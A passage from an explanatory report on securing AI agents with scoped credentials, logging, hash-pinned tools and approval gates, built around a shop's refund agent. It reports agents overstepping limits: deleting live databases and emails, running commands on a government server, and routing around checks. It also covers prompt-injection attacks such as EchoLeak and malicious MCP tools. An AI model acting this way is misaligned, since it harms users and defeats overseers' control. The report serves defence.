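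Some experimental evidence supports this step. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested defences including scoped credentials, lists of permitted or forbidden actions, and spending caps. Across five models, 26 of 730 sessions with such a defence ended in harm (3.6%). When the team rewrote the scenario to get around the defence, 98 of 352 sessions did (28%). The rewritten scenarios got past checks that recognised an action by its form, such as matching a web address against a list. A payment company's rule refusing every refund outside one order should hold up better, because it does not depend on how the agent phrases the request. However, the published totals do not separate scoped credentials from the other defences.

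In the same experiments, GPT-5.6-luna finished the user's task in 57 of 120 sessions (48%) with these defences and in 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. There is therefore no sign that the restrictions hindered the work. However, the two figures come from different mixes of tasks, and unforeseen needs would arise more often in a real deployment than in a test.

Access controls also have to keep test systems apart from live ones. PocketOS had a staging environment, but a credential the agent could reach also gave access to the live environment. Aquino adds that the volume had the same name in both. Using different names takes little effort, but real separation needs separate accounts or projects, separate credentials and a second database, and somebody must keep the test data realistic enough to reveal faults. Developers also can no longer quickly check a fix against the live data that caused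 the problem. Amazon also pointed to access controls when explaining the Kiro deletion.

Offering the agent a safe test system is a much weaker protection if the live one stays open. Wang, Alam and colleagues studied replications of incidents that already contained a safe way to do the job, such as a command that runs the tests against a temporary database. The agents mostly took the most direct path they knew. In incidents the models had tended to repeat, harm still occurred in 67% to 100% of sessions, depending on the model. Naming the safe way in the task reduced this to between 17% and 60%.

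That result casts doubt on Railway's assurance that an agent using its MCP connection cannot go rogue. Abdelwahab bases this conclusion on the connection's controls, which give agents a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and access only to the projects that the customer selects. These controls are good, but the PocketOS agent sent its request straight to the API with a token from a file, and an agent with the MCP connection could still do that if it found such a token.

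### Credentials the agent can find

An agent that can run commands can read any file that its user account can read. Before launch, someone should search that account for configuration files, environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), command history and saved browser sign-ins, then delete or move whatever the task does not need. It is cleaner to run the agent on a fresh machine or in a container, an isolated environment that holds only what its owner put there. Developers tend to dislike this because their own computers already have every tool installed and every account signed in.

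Sign-ins saved in a browser are easy to overlook. Wang, Alam and colleagues built a replication around a government statistics portal with a restricted area, which the agent could enter using a saved sign-in. The five models entered it in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. The one exception was a session with GPT-5.6-luna, which entered the area in 21 of 30 repeat runs. The researchers also tried a check that refused to fill in a saved password on any site the user had not named. When the page instead offered a button that reused the existing login, GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three sessions. An empty browser profile would have removed both routes, but the user would then have to sign in by hand for tasks that need an account.

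The replication is modelled on a real case, but the real agent does not appear to have used a saved sign-in. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. He said the agent had found a way around repeated blocks.

Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the site conflicted with the earlier account. The portal had added a login page in 2025, but its code sent visitors who wanted statistics to a guest entrance that required no credentials. The same code published internal file names. The files that the agent had supposedly written to the server could have been chart images that the portal generated for any visitor.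 Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense.

Later disclosures settled part of this. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's email notifying the agency that runs the portal. According to the email, the model found that the page where anyone can request a report would also pass commands to the server, which ran them "without a private account or password". The model read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The doubters were right that the model needed no login, but running commands on someone else's server goes well beyond reading a public page. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models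 accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

The 14 sessions out of 15 are therefore good evidence that agents will use a sign-in they come across, but poor evidence about what happened in Australia. The real case points to a different gap in the procedure, because that agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, could do damage with only a connection to the open internet and no credential. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by blocking live internet access in its research environments and supplying web pages from stored copies. A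 company that wants the same protection should list the addresses the agent may contact as well as the operations it may perform. Stored copies go out of date, and many sites that build pages on request won't work from them. This is less of a problem for the refund agent, which needs to reach only four systems.

The last setting is an expiry date. Abdelwahab describes the PocketOS token as long-lived. If it had expired after the domain work, the agent could not have used it. Expiry does not limit what an agent can do while a credential is valid, though, and even a short lifetime would be longer than the nine seconds the agent took. Short lifetimes also create a new way for the agent to fail. If the refund key expires on a Saturday and the renewal fails, customers wait until Monday. Automatic renewal reduces that risk, but it relies on a longer-lived secret, which the company has to keep where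 the agent cannot read it.

### The refund agent's payment key

The furniture shop's agent already has a credential that lets it read orders but not change them. Suppose, however, that for payments, whoever set up the harness copied the key that the shop's accounts software uses, because it was at hand.

| Operation in the payment account | What the key permits | What the refund task needs |
|---|---|---|
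| Read payments | Every payment | The payment for the order in the complaint |
| Refund a payment | Any payment, up to the amount that remains | That payment, up to the price of the damaged item |
| Charge a saved card | Yes | No |
| Send the balance to a bank account | Yes | No |
| Delete customer records | Yes | No |
| Create further keys | Yes | No |

To see what the extra permissions could cost, suppose the shop takes 800 orders a day at an average of £100, its most expensive sofa costs £2,400, and its payment account holds £250,000. Nobody checks the account between Friday evening and Monday morning, and about 100 refund requests arrive in that time. Ignoring weekend sales, the most the shop can lose is the account balance or the total the key lets the agent pay out, whichever is smaller.

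| Scope of the key | Largest single payment | Largest loss by Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | £250,000 | £250,000 |
| Refunds only, on any payment | £2,400 | £250,000 |
| Refunds only, on the order each request concerns | £2,400 | £240,000 |
| As above, with at most £100 per order | £100 | £10,000 |
| As above, with at most £5,000 in total until staff reset the limit | £100 | £5,000 |

Limiting the key to refunds protects the customer records and prevents the agent from emptying the account in one call, but it does not lower the largest possible loss. Payments from the past 30 days alone come to 800 × 30 × £100, or £2.4 million, almost ten times the £250,000 balance. An agent stuck in a loop that refunded an average order every five seconds would empty the account after 2,500 refunds, in about three and a half hours.

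Tying each refund to the order in the complaint would have stopped the refund for the £460 desk, because the woman with the broken lamp never bought the desk. It would barely reduce the maximum possible loss, since in theory all 100 customers could have bought the £2,400 sofa. At the average price, wrongly refunding all 100 customers would cost the shop £10,000. The £100 limit guarantees that the loss can't exceed that amount. The limit has to apply to the order and not to each call, because the payment company accepts partial refunds, and an agent could otherwise pay back the sofa in 24 refunds of £100.

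The overall limit is the least inconvenient of these. If the refunds small enough for the agent average £40, an ordinary weekend's refunds total no more than £4,000, which is below the £5,000 limit. The £100 limit is more inconvenient because customers who want refunds on more expensive items have to wait for a member of staff. If the payment company offers neither limit as a setting on its keys, the shop has to build the small service described above and give the agent access to that instead of the key.

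Nobody can calculate, in pounds, the most damage the mailbox credential could cause. It lets the agent read every message customers have sent to the support address and write to anyone in the shop's name. The task only requires reading the current conversation and replying to the person who started it.

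## Connecting outside tools and recording what passes through them

A narrow credential limits what an agent can do in one system, but it doesn't limit what information the agent carries from that system to another. Suppose the furniture shop adds a tool from a parcel-tracking company so that its refund agent can check whether the courier reported the lamp as damaged. The harness requests a list of tools from the company's server, usually through MCP. The server returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The harness puts this text into the model's context because the model can only choose tools described there.

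When the model calls the tool, the tracking company receives whatever the model wrote as input, which might be a parcel number or the customer's whole complaint. The company's answer comes back as text in the model's context. An outsider has therefore written both the tool's description and its results, and the model may treat either as an instruction. *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP tool had commands hidden in its description. The assistant that used the tool sent out data from a private code repository.

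### How current models handle a malicious tool

Untrusted components caused more harm in the ROGUE-AI experiments than any other root cause. Wang, Alam and colleagues use the term for tools, packages and similar add-ons that were malicious from the start or changed after someone approved them. In 13 replications with such a component, the five models caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, and in none of the control sessions.

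The models did much better when the hostile text came from a web page, an email or another outside source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in none of the sessions with untrusted instructions, but in 62% of those with untrusted components. The researchers' explanation is that an agent trusts whatever its user has installed, so it obeys a malicious component's directions for installing and using it. In 28 of 30 repeat sessions, for example, GPT-5.6-luna ran the installer of a malicious skill (a package of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task).

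These rates reflect the test setup as well as the models' judgement. In two of the replications, a malicious mail server copies every message to a hidden recipient, so sending any email counts as harm. GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through such a server in all 30 repeat sessions, and a careful human assistant might have done the same. The shop has to catch a bad tool before connecting it, because the model is unlikely to catch it afterwards.

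### EchoLeak, a demonstrated flaw

Private data can also leak when none of the tools is malicious. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025 about a flaw they called EchoLeak. Microsoft finished its patch in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June.

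The attack needed one email, written so that Copilot would treat part of it as instructions and send private data out. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, explains that the attack combined several bypasses. One evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and another got around the removal of links. Security researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open a link. The victim did have to use Copilot, which retrieved the email while answering the victim's own request.

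TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it without requiring customers to act. Microsoft also said that no attacker had reached users' sensitive data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Kumar and colleagues therefore record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm, although Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their paper's title.

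Copilot was supposed to read email, consult documents and display answers, and the danger came from combining these functions. Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" to describe a system that has access to private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send data out. Displaying an answer can itself send data out. In four similar exploits that Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt, the product loaded an image named in the agent's reply, and the request for that image carried the data to the attacker.

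The shop's refund agent already has all three elements, because it reads customers' orders, receives emails from strangers and sends emails. Checking each connection separately would miss the combination. If data can pass from any connected system to any other, four systems have 4 × 3 = 12 possible routes, and adding the parcel tool raises the number to 5 × 4 = 20.

Current models offer some protection. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 12 published prompt injection exploits against commercial products, including EchoLeak, and tested five models on them. The models caused harm in two of 180 sessions. The attacker's text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so failed delivery does not fully explain the low rate. No model reproduced EchoLeak, even after the team revised the build, and Claude Haiku 4.5 described the injected requests as attacks and refused them. GPT-4.1-mini,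 an older model, reproduced five of the eight exploits the team tested it on.

But a real attacker can keep revising the text until something works. Wang, Alam and colleagues cite Nasr and others, who defeated 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to each. A shop that holds thousands of customers' addresses would be unwise to rely on the model's refusal alone.

Agents can leak private material through permitted routes without any attacker. In 2026, Glow Security disclosed a leak it named PixelLeak, in which coding agents had pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. Wang, Alam and colleagues attribute the leak to unchecked authority. In their replication, neither Codex CLI nor Claude Code published the screenshots, but each ran only three times.

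### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens, a realised breach

Drift is a Salesloft chatbot that companies put on their websites and can connect to other software. Many connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records and support cases. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software.

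Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from about 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen, an analyst at Google, as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

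The tokens were valid, so the thief did not need to mislead the chatbot's model or find a flaw in Salesforce. Defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. This was a theft from a supplier of an AI product, which is a different category from an agent's mistake.

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed account. Attackers stole the text of its support cases, in which Cloudflare then found 104 access tokens for its own services. Cloudflare does not ask customers to share such secrets in support cases, but customers sometimes paste them in while describing a problem. Cloudflare replaced the tokens and found no sign of misuse. Still, connecting a chat window had put credentials for an unrelated service at risk.

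On 20 August, the supplier, Salesloft, first warned customers of a security issue and urged them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert did not mention stolen tokens. On 23 August, six days after the thief had copied its data, Cloudflare learned that the breach affected it.

OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, released one for agentic applications in December 2025. Four of its ten entries directly concern outside connections. The definitions in this section follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI*.

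| OWASP entry | What it covers | A matching case |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's goals or decisions | EchoLeak |
| ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully, for instance by chaining them unsafely | Screenshots in public repositories |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The agent reuses, extends or leaks credentials or access | Stolen Drift tokens |
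| ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Compromised tools, prompts or plugins change behaviour or expose data | A tool that changes after approval |

EchoLeak is OWASP's own example, while the other three matches are approximate. In their launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) group EchoLeak with events such as the Replit deletion and say these "are not theoretical risks". That is a fair description of EchoLeak, because the flaw was in a product people used. But the post does not separate flaws that researchers demonstrated from events that harmed someone, so a company can't use it to judge which risks have caused the most harm.

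### Listing and reviewing what the agent can reach

Controlling connections starts with an inventory of them. For each tool, it should list the publisher, the approved version, the data the tool receives, where it can send data, the credential it uses and who can disconnect it. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* also lists models, prompt templates, datasets, registries and update channels as outside components that someone could compromise.

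Knowing who can disconnect a tool matters most during a breach. Salesloft could invalidate OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had linked Drift to other software with API keys they managed themselves. Those customers had to find each key and revoke it with the other software's provider. Without an inventory, they would have been looking for keys that an employee might have created years before.

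An inventory also goes out of date when a supplier changes its own suppliers. Salesloft announced new subprocessors (other companies that help provide its service) for products including Drift, effective 9 February, 20 March and 30 May 2026. A customer that reviewed Drift only once a year could have missed all three changes.

Some connections are easy to overlook because nobody intended them as tools. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this by replicating one early step in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. They ran 70 agents in separate containers on an offline network. Half could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent. A configuration file listed a shared message board, which the agents had not been assigned but were not forbidden to use.

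The first request for a key appeared on the board 62 seconds after the first agent started. Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests, and all 35 read other agents' posts. In the control, the same configuration line listed a read-only copy of the board instead. The original board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. So one line of configuration was enough for the agents to begin coordinating.

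A rule in the prompt did not reliably prevent this. In another run, the researchers told agents not to message other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. That run also included a sentence about scoring that was missing from the original incident report, so the result does not show that the rule made matters worse. No agent obtained a key, because the agents that held the keys never opened the board. The researchers advise keeping shared services out of such environments altogether.

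OWASP's list includes insecure communication between agents (ASI07), but the list's launch post illustrates the risk with forged messages. The messages on this board were genuine, and the people who set up the environment had provided a channel without deciding whether the agents should use it.

For the furniture shop, the review means reading every tool description and configuration file the agent can see, and removing whatever the refund task does not need. If the parcel company also offers tools for booking collections and changing delivery addresses, the shop should leave them out. A reviewer should also look at the code of any package that will run on the shop's machines. A small shop may have nobody able to do this, which is a good reason to connect fewer tools.

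### Fixing the approved version with a hash

Approving a tool gives little protection if its publisher can change it afterwards. In 2025, Check Point Research disclosed this kind of problem in Cursor, the coding agent that PocketOS later used. Wang, Alam and colleagues recreated it with an MCP tool whose description changes after the user has approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a hash of the description.

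A hash function turns text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and changing even a comma almost always gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody has a practical way to write a different text with the same value. If H is the function and d₀ is the description that the reviewer read, the harness stores H(d₀) at approval. Before every call, it computes the hash of the current description d and allows the call only if

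H(d) = H(d₀).

The name-based check failed because the name stayed the same while the text under it changed. The hash's perfect result is expected, since ordinary code blocks the call regardless of the model's output. But we can infer little from it about changes that leave the description alone. For example, the mail server that adds a hidden recipient could do so without changing its description.

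A package that runs on the shop's own machines allows a stronger check, because the shop can hash all of its code. Developers often do this with a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package in a project and usually its hash. *Package security problems for AI agents* warns that agents routinely regenerate lockfiles and install fresh packages. An agent that can rewrite the lockfile can replace approved versions with unreviewed ones, so the harness should make the file read-only.

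The parcel tool runs on the tracking company's server, where the shop cannot see the code. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) argues that software should permit a tool to run based on cryptographic provenance, or proof of where it came from, and not because the action seems plausible to a model. Such proof would expose an impostor, but it would not reveal that a genuine supplier had changed its product or lost control of its systems. It also would not show that the information a genuine tool returns is safe to act on.

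The main drawback of fixing versions is that even small changes interrupt the agent's work. If the parcel company corrects a spelling mistake in its tool's description on Saturday, the hash changes and the agent loses the tool until somebody approves the new text. Showing the reviewer which words changed speeds up approval. Approving updates automatically would avoid the delay, but would also restore the weakness the hash was meant to remove.

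### Limiting where data may go

Even an approved tool should receive only the data it needs. The parcel company, for example, needs a tracking number but not the customer's name, email or photograph of the lamp. The shop can enforce this by giving the tool a single input field that accepts only a valid tracking number. If the tool accepts free text, the model may send the whole complaint.

Controlling what moves between tools is harder. One method is data-flow tracking, in which the harness labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label on anything produced from it. Before sending data out, the harness checks whether data with that label may go to the recipient. TechRepublic reports that Aim Labs researchers made a similar point about EchoLeak, arguing that a low-privilege email should not be able to relate to privileged data.

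In the ROGUE-AI tests, no harm occurred in the 141 sessions that used data-flow tracking, alone or combined with other defences. When the researchers rewrote the scenarios to get around the tracking, three of 62 sessions ended in harm. In the original scenarios, harm occurred in 26 of 198 sessions (13%) that instead gave the model instructions or labels, or had another model monitor its actions.

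Searching outgoing text for forbidden content is weaker than tracking where the content came from. In one replication, a check scanned messages for account balances. The rewritten attack requested the balances in an attached spreadsheet, which the check did not examine. A label based on the source would still apply after the data changed format, provided the harness tracked the data into the attachment.

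A language model blends everything in its context, so when the refund agent reads an order and an email and then writes a reply, the harness cannot trace which words came from which source. It has to treat the reply as containing material from both. If the agent handles several customers in one session, every later reply will carry all their labels and the harness will block it. The shop therefore needs to start a fresh context for each customer.

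With that arrangement, the harness can use a simple rule that a reply may go only to the person who started the conversation, and only if every record in the context belongs to her. If the agent misreads order 10482 as 10428, the other customer's record enters the context and the harness holds the reply, so a privacy rule catches an ordinary error. The rule would not stop the £460 refund, however, because the payment company is an approved recipient for payment details and the refund goes out before the email.

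There is little evidence that tracking makes agents less useful. GPT-5.6-luna finished 18 of 27 tasks with tracking, a larger share than it finished without any defence, though the two sets of tasks were different. Building the labels into every tool is expensive for a small company. The shop could get much of the benefit by fixing each email's recipient in code, so that the model writes the message but cannot choose the address.

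### What to log for each call

Logging lets the shop discover failures that its other controls miss. The harness should write the log, because an agent's final message often omits the harm. Each entry should show who made the call, what they asked for and what came back.

| Log field | Failure it can expose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caller: account, credential and network address | Someone else using the agent's token | A Drift token used from an unknown address |
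| Tool name and hash of its description | A change after approval | An MCP tool with a new description |
| Arguments | A wrong target, a wrong amount or private data sent to an outsider | A lookup for order 10428 when the email says 10482 |
| Result | Injected instructions, a hazard the agent missed or an action it later denied | A record with a stranger's name on it |
| Time | A loop or an unusually large burst of activity | A refund every five seconds |

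The arguments and results are most useful together. If the log recorded only that the lookup succeeded, the refund for the desk would look normal. The argument shows the transposed digits, and the result shows that the agent had received the wrong customer's name before it issued the refund.

A log kept by the harness still misses what happens outside the harness. The thief who stole Drift's tokens connected to Salesforce directly, so a customer's own harness would have recorded nothing. The log would also omit the hidden recipient added by a malicious mail server and show only the address the agent supplied. To find these failures, the shop must compare its own log with the records of the systems at the other end. Cloudflare says that logs of traffic between two outside companies can be difficult to capture but are essential for a security team.

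Cloudflare's timeline shows how early the caller field could have revealed the attack. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the stolen credential at 22:14 UTC on 12 August. Over the next few days, the attacker studied the records, counted the support cases and checked how much data the system would release. The export began at 11:11 on 17 August and took just over three minutes. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of network addresses, and that customers should treat any successful connection from elsewhere as suspect. An alert on the first login could have given Cloudflare about four and a half days to act, if it had reached someone able to disconnect Drift. A rule that refused unknown addresses would have blocked the login.

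The attacker deleted the export job less than a minute after it finished. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the logs that remained, and Larsen and colleagues also found that deleting such jobs left the logs intact. The refund agent's log should have the same protection, so the agent's credentials must not let it edit or delete entries.

A complete log can become a store of secrets, as Cloudflare's support cases did. The shop should mask passwords, access keys and card numbers before the harness writes an entry, limit who can read the log, and delete old entries on a fixed schedule. The harness can replace a long random access key with its hash. If someone later reports that key stolen, the shop can hash it and search the log to see whether it passed through the agent.

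## Placing approval gates before consequential actions

An approval gate can stop a mistaken refund before the money is sent, whereas a log shows the mistake only afterward. But each approval takes someone's time, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them, so whoever sets up the agent has to decide which actions are worth holding for approval.

### Sorting the agent's actions

Whether an action needs approval depends on whether anyone can undo it, how much harm it could do, and to whom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) scores harm from 0 to 10 using all three factors. Overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace scores 0 because the user can fully undo it. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic graded past sessions this way, but the furniture shop can ask the same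 questions about each operation before launch.

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Worst result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Nothing to undo | None outside the harness | Free passage |
| Draft a reply | Yes | Staff discard the draft | Free passage |
| Email the person who wrote in | No | One customer reads a false statement | Free passage, with the recipient fixed in code |
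| Refund up to £100 on the order in the complaint | Not reliably | The shop loses £100 | Cap |
| Refund more than £100 | Not reliably | The shop loses up to £2,400 | Gate |
| Delete customer records | No | The shop loses data on every customer | No permission |

The agent can send emails and issue small refunds without approval, even though the shop can't take them back, because a fixed recipient and a cap keep the damage small. The gate is for actions that the task needs but where a mistake would still do too much damage. The shop can choose to risk £100 of its own money, but if the agent could charge customers a £5 return fee, that should also need approval, because the customers never agreed to the risk.

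Most of an agent's actions usually need no approval. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team's agent that diagnoses faults in a live service. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, which leaves 3.1% to consider for a gate.

A command's name does not always reveal its class. Running a project's tests is normally harmless, but in the rebuilt Replit incident it emptied a live table. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial solution, in which a classifier (a model that allows or blocks each action) replaces the human approver and is instructed to judge an action's real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier examines the script. But it does not receive the output of earlier tool calls, so it could miss a shared database that appeared only in that output. A gate at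 the database is more reliable because it can block an unapproved deletion no matter which program requests it.

### Keeping the rule and the consent outside the prompt

The shop could instead write in the system prompt that the agent must ask for approval before refunding more than £100. The model would often comply, but this instruction is not a gate, because the harness would still send a £460 refund if the model requested one.

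Wang, Alam and colleagues found that such a line achieves little. They reran replications in which current models had usually caused harm, with one element changed. Without any change, the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. In the replications that contained a rule against the harmful action, restating the rule in the user's message still left harm at 67% to 80%. A note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in one of 40 sessions, but the rate for the other models was as high as 62%. Writing such a note also requires someone to know about the hazard beforehand.

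A rule in the prompt can also be lost when the harness shortens the conversation history. In one incident in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, a user told an assistant built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness, to suggest deletions but not make them. OpenClaw dropped that instruction when it shortened the history, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. GPT-5.6-luna did not do this in 30 runs of the replication, so the mistake may now be less common. A harness can prevent this mistake altogether by storing the rule in its own settings and checking every deletion against it.

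Consent needs the same treatment as the rule, because when approval exists only as a sentence in the conversation, a model has to interpret what it covers. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee authorised, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed code change) but had not authorised a force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history.

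An explicit record of each approval removes the need to interpret what it covers. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the harness records each approval along with who or what gave it and the exact call it covers. A later check accepts an action only if the approval came before it and has the same session, action identifier, tool and inputs. If the shop's harness ran this check before every large refund, a clerk's approval of £240 for a damaged chair could not authorise £460 for a desk. The model could not create an approval by writing that it had one, provided it could not edit the harness's records.

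Hua and colleagues run the check after the agent has acted, to settle claims against money the agent's provider has deposited. Across three sets of test tasks, they detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. When they changed the harnesses to produce explicit records of authorisations and other security-relevant details, the figure rose to 79.8%, while false alarms rose from 6.7% to 7.4%. These results are good evidence that structured records make violations easier to find, but they do not measure how much harm a gate using those records would prevent.

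### Actions that never reach the gate

An agent can bypass a gate simply by looking for another way to finish its task. The PocketOS agent had a rule against destructive git commands, but it deleted the database through a web request. In a case Anthropic describes, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Anthropic also describes a session in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked that attempt, which a gate on the internal drive alone would not have stopped.

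Users often weaken approval gates themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do most of what a shell command can. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules. Even a well-chosen approval covers only the decision to start a command. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) warns that Kiro's approval feature doesn't limit what a command can access once it is running. Kiro offers a sandbox, an isolated environment for running commands, as a separate protection.

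Sometimes no gate covers a consequential operation. Railway delayed deletions in its dashboard but not in its API, and Stripe's direct refund call has no confirmation step. A gate on the agent can also be in the wrong place. In March 2026, after several outages on its retail website, Amazon said one involved an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. The tool had drawn the advice from an outdated internal wiki. A gate on the tool's actions would not have been triggered, because the engineer was the one who acted on the advice. A check on changes to the live site would have applied whether a person or an agent made them.

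### The Kiro outage

A gate also fails when the agent inherits the authority of the person who should be checking it. The best-known reported case is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in mid-December 2025, which the Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption to a system used by customers lasted 13 hours.

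The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A second approver is useful because someone who did not plan the change looks at it afresh. If Kiro's actions count as the engineer's own and nobody else has to approve them, the only person who can check them is the engineer, who has already handed the job to Kiro. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

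Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions, and no customers had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

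Both accounts include an outage, an engineer with too much access and some involvement by an AI tool. They disagree mainly over whether to call the access or the tool the cause. Amazon called the tool's involvement a coincidence, but TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

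If the engineer's role had not permitted the deletion, neither Kiro nor the engineer could have carried it out, which supports Amazon's point about access. If the engineer had held the same role but worked by hand, the deletion would still have been possible, as Amazon argues, but it might have been much less likely. Testing that would require comparing how often engineers and agents delete an environment in the same circumstances. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no such comparison. The failed ROGUE-AI replication doesn't settle the question either, because it lacks the context of the real event.

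Amazon's point about authorisation doesn't establish whether there was an approval gate that day. Kiro may have requested approval and the engineer granted it, in which case the gate failed, or the engineer may have configured Kiro not to ask, in which case there was no gate. Either way, any request would have gone to the person who had started the job.

After the outage, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to production (live) systems. Peer review adds the second person that the newspaper's sources said was missing, which fixing a misconfigured role would not do. This supports their account only a little, because companies often add several safeguards after a failure without believing that each one would have prevented it. A company deploying an agent can act on both accounts by giving the agent its own, narrower role and requiring someone other than the person who started the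 agent to approve deletions in live systems.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was partly about which division it belonged to.

### What Amazon changed in its review rules

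The peer review rule at AWS is the only change Amazon has plainly confirmed, and The Stack noted that the company did not say who counts as a peer. The later changes concern the retail business. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

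Internal documents reported by several outlets nevertheless describe stricter reviews. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* presents the reviews as a temporary programme for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Engineers changing those systems had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) quotes a senior vice president's plan to add "controlled friction" to the most critical parts of the retail business.

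Amazon's denial and these documents can both be accurate if the extra approvals applied to important systems whether or not anyone had used AI. That would be a sensible way to place a gate, because a faulty change to the checkout loses orders whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI may still have played a part in the decision, however. Roytburg cites a Financial Times report that the document prepared for an internal meeting first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the outages, and that this reference was removed before the meeting.

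### Approval by habit

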